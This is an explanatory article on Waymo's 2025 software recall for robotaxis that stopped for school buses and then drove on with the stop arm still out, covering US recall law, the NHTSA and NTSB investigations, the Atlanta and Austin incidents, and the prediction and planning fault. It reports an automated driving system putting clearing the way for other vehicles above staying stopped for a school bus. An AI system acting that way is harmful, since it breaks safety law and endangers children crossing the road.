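# Waymo's 2025 software recall for robotaxis passing stopped school buses

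## School bus stop laws, Waymo's driving system and US vehicle recalls

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, filed a safety recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls in the US. Waymo's driverless cars could stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out, then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which Waymo described the defect, the recall covers 3,067 of the company's fifth-generation automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human. Waymo reported no collisions from the behavior.

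### The duty to stop for a school bus

American school buses flash amber lights as they slow for a stop, to warn nearby drivers, and red lights once they have stopped and children are getting on or off. The stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, is usually used with the red lights. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk where the bus driver can see them.

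The lights and stop arm are for other drivers, but the bar is there because the bus itself can hit the children it carries. School buses, or vehicles used as school buses, struck 56% of the school-age pedestrians who died in school-transport crashes between 2008 and 2017, according to *School Buses and School Zones* (2020), a teaching sheet from TMCEC, which trains Texas's municipal court staff.

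Most of the known Waymo violations happened in Texas, where section 545.066 of the state's *Transportation Code* covers stopped school buses. When a bus has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student and is showing its visual signal (in practice, its flashing red lights), drivers coming from either direction must stop before reaching it. They may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to go, or the visual signal is turned off. The duty to stop does not depend on the bus's stop arm, and a Texas bus need not have a stop sign at all, as ABC13 noted in *Take caution as school buses start running for the new school year*.

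The driver has to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo recall is about cars that stop but leave too early. Leaving even ten seconds early breaks the same section of the law as never slowing down.

Human drivers tend to get confused about when oncoming traffic must stop for a school bus. In Texas, a driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, but roadways count as separate only if they are divided by a physical barrier, a space where vehicles may not drive, or a dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane does not count. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two through-lanes each way and a turn lane between them, so oncoming drivers must stop for a bus there. Drivers also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone on a controlled-access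 highway where pedestrians may not cross.

A first offense carries a fine of $500 to $1,250, and a second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000. The offense doesn't require an injury or near miss, but the charge is more serious if the driver badly injures someone. Texas law also extends a duty placed on an "operator" to the vehicle, which makes the rule easier to apply to a car with an empty driver's seat. Georgia, where the incident that prompted the federal investigation took place, has much the same rule. Traffic from either direction must stop for a bus showing its signals, unless the bus is on a separate roadway, and wait until the bus moves or the signals go off.

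### What a Level 4 system does

Waymo describes its ADS as Level 4 on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to the NTSB's summary of the definition, a Level 4 vehicle handles all of the driving and the monitoring it requires, but only within a restricted area or set of conditions. Nobody has to be ready to take over, and if something fails, the system is supposed to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Driver-assistance features in ordinary private cars, by contrast, rely on a person to watch the road and correct mistakes. A Waymo car can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere, but it keeps driving itself while it waits for the answer and after it gets one.

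With no driver to catch an error, the software has to handle the whole encounter with a school bus correctly, which involves three tasks.

In the detection step, the system must use its sensors to recognize that the vehicle ahead is a school bus, that its lights are flashing red rather than amber, and that its stop arm is out, even if another vehicle is blocking part of the view. In the prediction step, it estimates what everything else on the road will do over the next few seconds, such as whether the bus is about to pull away, whether a child on the curb will cross, or whether the car behind will try to pass. The planning step uses both results to choose the car's own motion. The planner has several aims, such as obeying signals and keeping out of other vehicles' way, and the software must determine which takes priority when they conflict.

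An error in any of these jobs looks the same on a bus camera, as a white car passing a stop arm. The video alone is not enough to tell which job failed, and fixing one may not fix the others. Waymo had an earlier recall over prediction, because the ADS could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle under tow. NHTSA acknowledged that recall in a letter, and Waymo had finished updating its cars by January 12, 2024. In the school bus recall, Waymo traced the fault to a change in prediction that led the planner to the wrong decision.

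Unlike one person's bad habit at school buses, a software defect affects every car that runs the release. On the recall form, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed products had the defect.

### What counts as a defect, and why software can be recalled

Federal vehicle safety law is in chapter 301 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Its purpose, as stated in NHTSA's compilation *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries. The law requires a recall when a vehicle or its equipment fails to comply with a federal safety standard or, as in Waymo's case, has a defect related to motor vehicle safety.

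Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines "defect" somewhat circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. Because the definition covers performance, a driverless car's system can qualify if it does the wrong thing on the road, even if no part physically fails. "Motor vehicle safety" means performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. Since the test is risk, a safety defect can exist before anyone is hurt. Waymo could therefore report a safety defect and state in the same document that no collision had occurred. It conceded only that driving past a stopped bus "may result in an increased risk of collision relative to remaining stationary".

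None of these definitions mentions software, but "motor vehicle equipment" includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, and an ADS is plainly a system. The recall paperwork suits software less well. Waymo's form has "N/A" for the part number, and *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's recall data, lists the problem under "Electrical System".

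Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises, as well as owners, purchasers and dealers. Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), gives the manufacturer five working days to report after determining that a defect is safety-related. The report must identify the affected products, explain how the manufacturer identified them, describe the defect and the remedy, and give a chronology of the main events behind the determination. Much of what the public knows about the Waymo fault comes from that chronology.

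The reporting deadline is counted from the manufacturer's determination, which can come well after the first incident or even after a repair. Waymo says its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, 2025. The copy of NHTSA's data lists the report as received on December 8, four working days later, while the posted form is dated December 10. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the regulation lets a manufacturer file the essential information first and add the rest once it is confirmed.

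Section 30120, which begins in the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, requires the manufacturer to remedy the defect without charge, and for a vehicle it may choose to repair, replace or refund. For most cars, the manufacturer writes to owners, who then take their cars to a dealer. "Recall" is a misleading word in Waymo's case because the company owns its whole affected fleet and had already installed new software by the time it filed, so it had no other owners to notify and no vehicles to bring in. In practice, the recall formally recorded the defect and its repair, and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to hold the company to.

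### In what sense the recall was voluntary

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced the recall late on Friday, December 5. Waymo called the recall voluntary, as did its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, in a statement that Good Morning America carried.

Waymo's recall was voluntary in the narrow sense that the government had not ordered it. To order a recall, the Secretary of Transportation must first make an initial decision that a safety defect exists, notify the manufacturer and publish a notice. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. Only after a final decision against the manufacturer does the Secretary order it to notify owners and provide a remedy. Waymo filed its recall before any of these steps took place.

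Once a manufacturer decides in good faith that its product has a safety-related defect, the statute requires it to report and remedy the defect. NHTSA's letter acknowledging a later Waymo recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described that recall as one to be "conducted pursuant to Federal law". Waymo controls the judgment that triggers these duties, and in the school bus case it made that judgment more than six weeks after a federal investigation began.

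### How NHTSA investigates, and what the NTSB does

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks into possible safety defects. Its first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation, which is meant to find out whether there is a defect, so opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found one. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation on Waymo and school buses, PE25013, on October 17, 2025, based on a single media report. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), says the investigation will examine how the ADS performs around stopped school buses, how Waymo designed it to comply with school bus laws, and how well it complies. ODI also wanted to find out how widespread the problem was. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and based on that figure and its contacts with the company, ODI concluded that other similar incidents had very likely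 already happened.

An information request is a formal letter, sent as part of an investigation, that puts detailed questions to the manufacturer and sets a deadline for answers. NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on December 3, the day after the Safety Board's decision, with answers due by January 20, 2026, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The agency also asks questions less formally. Nine days before that letter, the NHTSA official who had approved the investigation sent Waymo a short email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times and whether it had a software fix.

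ODI opens a recall query after a manufacturer has issued a recall and described the defect and its remedy. It then assesses whether the remedy was enough. NHTSA announced the recall query on Waymo's school bus remedy, RQ26006, on November 9, 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA would assess whether the software update had adequately addressed the defect and look for the causes of the later incidents. These questions are separate because a remedy can fix the fault the manufacturer identified while cars keep passing buses for another reason. NHTSA would then have to consider whether that reason is also a defect.

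The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has also been investigating some of the same incidents. It is an independent agency that determines the probable cause of an event and recommends changes, but it does not regulate and cannot order a recall or fine a manufacturer. Its Waymo investigation covers the incidents that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) reported, and both the district and Waymo are parties to it.

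NHTSA has stronger powers than the NTSB, but the law limits them to defects in vehicles and equipment. The NTSB can investigate any cause, including a person's mistake. In the January 2026 incident, a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer about the bus. It is less clear whether a mistake like that counts as part of an automated driving system's "performance" under the statute than whether a software release does.

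## The incidents and official demands that led to the recall

### Atlanta, September 22, 2025

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and approached a stopped school bus. Students were getting off the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm out. According to NHTSA's later description, the car stopped facing the right side of the bus, then turned briefly right to avoid hitting the bus's front right end. It then turned left to cross in front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm near the students on the right, and turned further left to drive along the full length of the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

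Children crossing the road walk around the end of the crossing control arm, roughly where the car drove. NHTSA did not report any child crossing at that moment and recorded no crash or injury. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of the car that month.

A Waymo spokesperson told Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters that the car had approached "from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible", had driven slowly around the front of the bus and had kept a safe distance from the children. Waymo also said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was trying to leave, according to *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, a story by the Austin station KXAN that NewsNation ran.

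This explains the start of the maneuver better than the rest. A stop arm swings out from the left side of a bus, so a car facing the right side could easily miss it. But the car then drove around to the left side and along the full length of the bus with the stop arm still out. In its statement, Waymo did not say whether the ADS detected the signals at that point, or whether it had recognized the vehicle as a school bus at all. The blocked driveway explains why the car had to go around the bus to get out, but not why it could not wait for the bus to leave.

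On its recall form, Waymo listed an event from the same day, September 22, as the first known case of the defect. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo wrote that it had found the event through its own field monitoring and that nobody had issued a citation. It did not name the city. NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped, while the car on the form only slowed, so these may well be two different cars. If they are, and if hidden signals caused the Atlanta incident, then the incident that started the federal investigation was not an example of the defect that the recall addressed.

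Atlanta Public Schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The newspaper obtained video of all six. In at least three, a car crossed a double yellow line to go around a bus. In the others, a car slowed or stopped briefly and then carried on. The district reported no injuries. The neighboring DeKalb County School District, where Waymo also operates, told the newspaper it had received no similar reports.

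Atlanta police mailed Waymo six notices of violation, each with a $1,000 fine. They could do this because they review school bus violations after the fact. But under a policy the department adopted in May 2025, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law in person writes a report instead of a ticket, because the local courts cannot yet process citations for autonomous vehicles. Georgia law allows an automated driving system to operate without a human driver but does not specify who counts as the driver in that case. Drew Ashby, a lawyer who represents people injured in crashes, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Waymo is the driver and that police could ticket it as one. He doubted, though, that prosecutors would want to take on such a complicated case, or that $1,000 would matter much to the company.

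### NHTSA opens an investigation

ODI opened investigation PE25013 on October 17, 25 days after the Atlanta incident, and NHTSA announced it the following Monday. ODI had received no complaints, and the summary table in the opening document listed no reports of such incidents from Waymo. ODI estimated that the investigation covered about 2,000 cars.

NHTSA had been in contact with Waymo about the Atlanta car before formally opening its investigation. NHTSA did not give the date of first contact.

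Waymo responded publicly on October 20, telling Sriram and Shepardson that it had "already developed and implemented improvements related to stopping for school buses" and would add more in its next software release. The planned additions fit the recall form, on which Waymo dated the start of its repair to November 5. But Waymo listed no earlier change in the form's chronology, so the improvements it said it had already made may have concerned some other part of how its cars deal with school buses.

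PE25013 remained open for just over a year. NHTSA closed it in November 2026 in favor of the recall query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### What Austin's bus cameras recorded

NHTSA correctly suspected that there had been other incidents. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses had been recording them since the first week of the school year.

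Every Austin ISD bus carries several cameras to catch drivers who pass it illegally while its red lights are on. The system automatically sends footage of apparent violations to BusPatrol, which supplies the cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an article for a school transport trade magazine, that the district installed BusPatrol's system on all 519 of its buses in 2024. NewsNation reported that stop-arm cameras were installed in 2016, but it may have meant an earlier system.

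Under a city ordinance, the district mails the notice of a violation to the car's registered owner. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explained that the registered owner of these cars is Waymo LLC. The process doesn't require anyone to notice that the driver's seat was empty. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations to owners of all kinds of vehicles between August and early December, and a few addressed to Waymo could easily go unnoticed among them.

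Travis Pickford, assistant chief of Austin ISD's police, said the department had received no reports from bus drivers about Waymo cars passing their buses. The district reviewed its footage only because of the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Pickford said the review showed both the number of violations and their "egregious nature."

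A district without cameras would probably have had no record of these incidents. Most of the known cases came from Austin, but that is weak evidence that Waymo's cars behaved worse there, because few other places had both the footage and a reason to search it.

The search and the weeks that followed turned up 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. In some of the videos that KXAN's reporters watched, the car drove past one stop arm, braked abruptly alongside the bus, and then passed a second stop arm. In others, it stopped for a few seconds and then steered around the bus while the stop arm was still out. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops, looks and goes.

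KXAN counted children in six of the videos. That number is a poor measure of the danger because some of the visible children may have been standing safely on the sidewalk, while the camera may have missed others who were about to cross.

Two of the November cases were clearer. On November 12, in north Austin, a Waymo car passed a bus while students were crossing the street. Two days later, on South First Street, another Waymo car stopped for a bus and waited while a student crossed in front of it, but then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane or got out of the road. This appears to be the incident that the district's lawyers singled out in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They added that the car continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where every other vehicle had stopped.

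Waymo said of the Austin incidents that its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". That may be true of the South First Street incident, since the student had already walked clear of the car's lane. But by that account, Waymo's software determined when the crossing was over, a decision Texas law leaves to the bus driver because another child may be about to follow.

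On the recall form, Waymo counted 12 citations that it attributed to the defect, fewer than the number of cases the cameras had recorded. All 12 were for events between September 25 and November 14. Austin's earliest violations date from August, and Atlanta's earliest case dates from May. Waymo traced the defect to a software release dated August 20, so it cannot explain all of the 2025 cases.

### The district asks Waymo to stop driving at school bus hours

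By late October Austin ISD had counted 12 violations. On October 29 its senior legal counsel wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and act immediately to fix the problem. The fines were trivial for a company of Waymo's size, but the letter mattered because a public body had now told Waymo of a repeated failure, with video of each case.

Waymo answered by letter on November 5. NewsNation quoted the company as saying it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars performed around school buses. The district read the letter as an assurance that the updates were already in place and would resolve the issue. But according to Waymo's own chronology, the rollout only began on November 5 and finished on November 17.

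The cameras then recorded five more violations by November 14, and the district's lawyers told Waymo that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed was fair. The evidence that the updates didn't work was weaker, because all five violations happened during the rollout, and some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Neither the district nor Waymo has said which version each car was running. The district had stronger evidence after December 1, when it recorded another violation two weeks after the rollout had ended.

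The district also learned of violations with a delay. It emailed Waymo about the problem on Tuesday, November 18, and by Thursday it knew of three more cases, though the most recent of the 19 had happened on Friday, November 14. The district's running total in those weeks therefore included violations from before the update was complete, so the total did not measure only how well the update worked.

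On November 20, Austin ISD emailed a letter to two of Waymo's lawyers. The district counted 19 violations, about one and a half a week since the start of the school year, and attached a record of them. It demanded that Waymo immediately stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district gave Waymo until the close of business that day to confirm, and said it was considering all its legal options.

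The letter's demand would have taken the cars off the road for a little over eight hours on a school day, with no fixed end date. It covered the whole service rather than only bus routes or particular streets. A narrower request might have been hard to define, since buses stop all over a large city.

Waymo refused, and Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that the company had disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. When KXAN asked whether it would comply, Waymo said it believed its software updates had meaningfully improved performance. On November 20, it wrote to the district to request an in-person meeting with its leaders to "mitigate the issues that led to the citations". Waymo was already attending monthly meetings with the Austin Police Department and the district's police. City officers raised their own complaints at these meetings, including that Waymo's cars sometimes disregarded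 an officer's directions if the traffic light was green.

Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, explained the district's position to KXAN, arguing that people who cared about student safety should stop doing something once they had documentation that it was creating a danger. Waymo maintained that it had dealt with the danger by changing the software. The district apparently had no way to compel Waymo to act on its own, beyond mailing more citations and threatening to sue, but its letter soon reached NHTSA.

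### NHTSA's questions

On Monday, November 24, ODI director Tanya Topka emailed Matthew Schwall, Waymo's director of safety and incident management, and mentioned the district's letter and its 19 incidents. She asked about the requested halt, about a software fix, and whether Waymo planned to file a recall for any such fix.

That last question was awkward for Waymo because it had been telling reporters and the school district for weeks that it had updated its software to deal with the problem. Waymo was responsible for judging whether a defect affected safety, so it could in principle have called the update a routine improvement. But it would have had to tell the regulator this about an update meant to keep its cars from driving past stopped school buses. In her email, which was only a few sentences long, Topka did not order a recall or say that NHTSA had found a defect.

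The information request that followed on December 3 was far longer, with 12 numbered requests, most of them in many parts. NHTSA broadly defined the behavior in question as passing a school bus while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or at any time while its stop arm is out. This definition covers cars that stopped but left too early, the behavior Waymo would later describe in its recall, as well as cars that never slowed down, so Waymo could not answer the request by explaining only one fault.

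NHTSA first asked Waymo for a full description of how it handles stopped school buses, including the criteria by which the automated driving system or a person giving remote assistance decides that the car may proceed despite a stopped bus. It also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with all applicable school bus laws, and why. NHTSA asked about remote assistance before it became a public issue. Six weeks later, remote assistance played a central part in one of the Austin incidents.

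NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each fifth-generation car in the country had encountered a stopped school bus. Nineteen violations in Austin could be a high or low failure rate, depending on whether Waymo's cars had met a few hundred stopped buses there or many thousands. Waymo was in a position to know that number, but the school district wasn't. NHTSA also asked for three years of complaints, field reports, lawsuits and citations, with each type counted separately.

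For each incident, the agency asked for the place and time, the software version, whether and when the car had called for remote assistance, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It asked Waymo to combine the video with a rendering of the paths the ADS had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. Stop-arm footage shows only that a car went past, but with these renderings an investigator could see whether the ADS had failed to recognize the bus, had misjudged what the bus would do, or had recognized it correctly and passed it anyway.

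NHTSA also required Waymo to list every relevant design change since March 4, 2020, and any that it might introduce within the next 120 days. Waymo had to provide documents on how it detects and classifies stopped school buses, and on how it decides to ground its fleet or restrict where and when its cars operate. The documents on grounding and restrictions are relevant to the dispute in Austin, since they would show what Waymo considers a good enough reason to stop driving. NHTSA also asked for Waymo's own assessment of what caused the behavior and the risk it posed.

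Waymo had 48 days, until January 20, 2026, to answer NHTSA. Even with an extension, it had to send whatever information it had by the original date. A late or incomplete answer could cost it as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, though the total for a connected series of violations could not exceed $139,356,994. These penalties apply to Waymo's response to NHTSA, not to its cars' driving.

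No reply from Waymo to this request appears to be public. A company can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential if it also supplies a redacted copy for the public, but that copy may reveal little. In the public version of Waymo's reply in another NHTSA investigation, PE26001, the answer to NHTSA's question about complaints and incident reports is blank. Waymo may therefore have told NHTSA privately how many stopped buses its cars had encountered, a figure that would put the Austin violations in proportion.

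### How Waymo reached its decision

On Thursday, December 4, the day after the information request, Reuters asked Waymo why it would not halt operations around Austin's schools and whether it would issue a recall. According to Shepardson in *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times*, Waymo answered neither question and repeated that it had quickly updated its software and would keep improving. Its Safety Board had already decided on a recall two days earlier. Waymo announced the decision late on Friday and confirmed that it would not suspend service. NHTSA received the filing the following week.

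The table sets the steps in Waymo's own chronology beside what the district and NHTSA were doing at the time.

| Date (2025) | Austin ISD and NHTSA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | | Field monitoring picks up the first known case of the defect |
| October, day not given | | Engineers identify the behavior and develop a software change |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens PE25013 | |
| October 29 | Austin ISD writes to Waymo about 12 violations | |
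| October 30 | | Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix and starts a risk analysis |
| November 5 | | Rollout begins; Waymo writes to Austin ISD |
| November 17 | | Rollout ends |
| November 20 | Austin ISD demands a halt | Waymo asks the district for a meeting |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall | |
| December 2 | | Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 3 | NHTSA sends its information request | |
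| December 5 | | Waymo announces the recall |
| December 10 | | Date on Waymo's recall report |

Waymo made two separate decisions here, to repair the software and to file a recall, and outside pressure bears on them differently.

The repair looks more like Waymo's own initiative. On October 30, one day after the district's first letter, Waymo's Field Safety Committee chose to send out the change as a hotfix, meaning an update outside the normal release schedule. By then the engineers had already found the behavior and written the change, which they could hardly have done overnight, so the letter may at most have sped up the decision. Waymo wrote that the work came out of an analysis of the rising rates at which its cars were passing buses with their stop arms out.

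NHTSA's influence on the repair is harder to rule out. Waymo dated its engineers' analysis only to October, and the agency had been in contact with the company before opening its investigation on October 17. The Atlanta video had also been on television since September. Three days after the investigation opened, Waymo told reporters that its next release would include more school bus updates, so some of the work had probably begun before the investigation opened. The published dates don't show whether it began before NHTSA first contacted Waymo.

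The case for outside influence is stronger for the recall. Every affected car had the new software by November 17, so Waymo did not need a recall to update the cars. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one 15 days later. In that time, the school district demanded a halt, and the head of ODI emailed to ask whether a recall was coming, eight days before the board's decision.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began analyzing the comparative risk of the behavior on October 30, more than three weeks before NHTSA raised the subject of a recall. When the Safety Board met on December 2, it reviewed information about the issue that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Under the law, a company is expected to study how dangerous a fault is and then decide whether it counts as a safety defect. The board might have reached the same decision on the same day even if nobody had written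 to Waymo. But Waymo did not say on the form when the risk analysis finished, or whether the board discussed NHTSA's email.

The information request, at least, did not cause the recall, because it arrived a day after the board had decided to issue one. However, Waymo could have expected such a request once the investigation was open. Waymo's silence toward Reuters on December 4 does not show that it was still undecided.

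An earlier recall gives some idea of Waymo's usual practice. In May 2025 it recalled software that had let its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers, a fault it had finished repairing by December 26, 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That recall came more than four months after the repair, while the school bus recall came less than three weeks after. The gap may have been shorter because of NHTSA's email, public attention to a fault that involved children, or simply a quicker internal review. The earlier recall doesn't show what Waymo does when it isn't under investigation, because NHTSA was also investigating Waymo cars then, for hitting stationary objects or responding unexpectedly to traffic signals.

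Waymo began its repair before the district or NHTSA had publicly asked for one, and it filed the recall after NHTSA had asked about it directly. Axios described the recall as a response to the federal investigation, which is a reasonable reading, though the dates alone don't prove it. No regulator ordered the recall, but calling it "voluntary" would be misleading if that suggested Waymo had disclosed a problem the authorities didn't know about.

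The recall was also the less burdensome of the two things Waymo had been asked for. It required some paperwork and a public admission that the old software had been defective. Waymo refused the other request, a halt that would have suspended its morning and late afternoon business in Austin until the district was satisfied.

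## The software fault named in the recall filing

In the recall report NHTSA posted, Waymo said its cars left stopped school buses too early because a software release had changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was holding up the bus or another vehicle. This explanation fits some of the recorded incidents well, but others happened too early or looked too different on video for it to apply.

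### How the car came to drive on

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, the company's term for vehicles such as public buses and school buses. These features are useful in ordinary traffic. For example, if a Waymo car is stopped where a city bus needs to swing wide around a corner, the car should move.

Applying this rule requires predicting what the bus will do, because a car is only in the bus's way if the bus is about to move. Motion prediction software typically generates several possible paths for each nearby road user, assigns each a probability, and updates them many times a second as new sensor data arrives.

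In the encounters Waymo described, the fault unfolded in four steps:

1. The car slows or stops for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car is yielding, the software predicts what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, intends to do.
3. From that prediction, the software calculates that the car may be in the other vehicle's way.
4. The planner moves the car forward to get it out of the way, although the bus's signals are still active.

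The fault could arise only in a car that was already yielding to the bus, so the software must have recognized the bus as one to yield to.

By the last step, the planner had conflicting requirements to wait for the bus and to get out of the way. Waymo wrote that the updated software does not "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary", which indicates that the old software could. That ranking was arguably a more basic mistake than the forecast that the bus was about to leave, because under Texas law such a forecast does not entitle a driver to go.

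### Why the August release exposed the problem

The features for priority vehicles already existed, but Waymo wrote that the behavior "only manifested" with the driverless software release dated August 20, 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents", meaning other road users. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting at a school bus was impeding a priority vehicle. By Waymo's account, this had not happened before, so the planner's wrong ranking of the two aims had made no difference.

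Waymo did not say that the new predictions were less accurate. The driver of a stopped bus intends to drive on eventually, and a method that detected this intention sooner could improve predictions in most traffic but cause trouble around stopped school buses. Waymo has not said how it tested the release, but if it mainly compared the new method's predictions with what road users went on to do, it could easily have missed the effect on the planner.

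The encounter below is an illustration. The street and the numbers are invented, and Waymo's real software is certainly more complicated.

Suppose a school bus has stopped just behind a parked delivery truck on a street with one lane each way. Its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. To get around the truck, the bus will have to enter the oncoming lane, where a Waymo car has stopped 40 feet in front of it. Suppose also that the software treats the car as being in the way whenever it estimates a greater than 30% chance that the bus will need that space in the next five seconds.

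With the old prediction method, the software gives a lot of weight to the bus standing still with its red lights on. It estimates a 5% chance that the bus will pull out, so the car doesn't count as being in the way, and the planner keeps it where it is. A child crosses, and after 25 seconds the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the stop arm. The estimate jumps to 90%. The car now counts as being in the way, but it is also free to go, so it drives on and leaves the bus room to pull out, which is what the rule about priority vehicles is for.

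In the same scene, the new method gives more weight to the truck blocking the bus's lane and to the angle of the bus's front wheels. It puts the chance at 40%, which is over the limit, so the software now counts the car as impeding a priority vehicle, and the planner ranks clearing the way above waiting. A few seconds after stopping, when it should have stayed stopped, the car drives along the left side of the bus and past the stop arm, perhaps just as a child is about to cross. Waymo stressed that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people kept working in these encounters, so the car should still have braked for a child in its path.

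Had the planner ranked waiting first, the car would have stayed put with either method.

### What Waymo left out

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on the recall form blank, but the description of the defect gives much of the same information. Waymo did not say what it had changed in the prediction method, or why the change led the software to treat a waiting car as an obstruction.

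The filing gave no more detail about when this happened than "in certain circumstances". Those circumstances must have been fairly unusual. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes a January 2026 statement by Waymo's Mauricio Peña that the company's cars dealt with thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If the fault had appeared at most of them, the cameras in Austin alone would probably have recorded it far more often than they did.

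Waymo also didn't say how often the vehicle supposedly held up was the school bus itself and how often it was another priority vehicle, such as a city bus behind the Waymo car. That breakdown would be useful because anyone with the video could check whether another such vehicle was present.

In its December information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing detail, including the company's assessment of the "failure mechanism(s)". Without those answers, outsiders can only test Waymo's explanation against the incident dates and video of what the cars did.

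### Violations from before the release

Waymo's first known case, on September 22, and all 12 citations it attributed to the fault came after it deployed the software broadly in mid-September. In October, its engineers were already investigating an increased rate of illegal passes. This timing is decent evidence that the software change contributed to the increase.

But the violations began before the software release was in wide use. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine by late January 2026, in a count that started in May 2025, about three months before the release date. Austin's first violations date from August 2025, weeks before Waymo had deployed the release broadly.

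The early Austin cases are not quite conclusive. Waymo wrote only that the *broad* deployment came in mid-September, so a few cars may have had the new software in late August. Its engineers also called the September 22 event only the first "known" one, so they could have missed earlier cases of the fault. Neither possibility would explain a violation in May.

Waymo's phrase "increased rates" suggests that its cars were already passing some stopped buses before the rate went up. Waymo did not explain those earlier cases. The cars may have had a separate problem, or the old prediction method may occasionally have triggered the same fault. If the old method did, Waymo was wrong that the behavior appeared only with the August release.

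The last of the 12 citations dates from November 14, while Waymo was still rolling out the update. It was probably for that day's incident on South First Street in Austin, in which the car waited for a student and then left too early, much as Waymo described. If Waymo attributed the citation correctly, the car was either still running the old software nine days into the rollout or had received an update that didn't work.

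### Cars that did not stop, or stopped too late

Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, wrote in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". His main objection is that the fault described on the recall form begins with a car that is stopped or stopping, but in many of the incidents the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down. The KXAN reporters whose story NewsNation ran also saw some Waymo cars fail to stop for the bus in the Austin videos.

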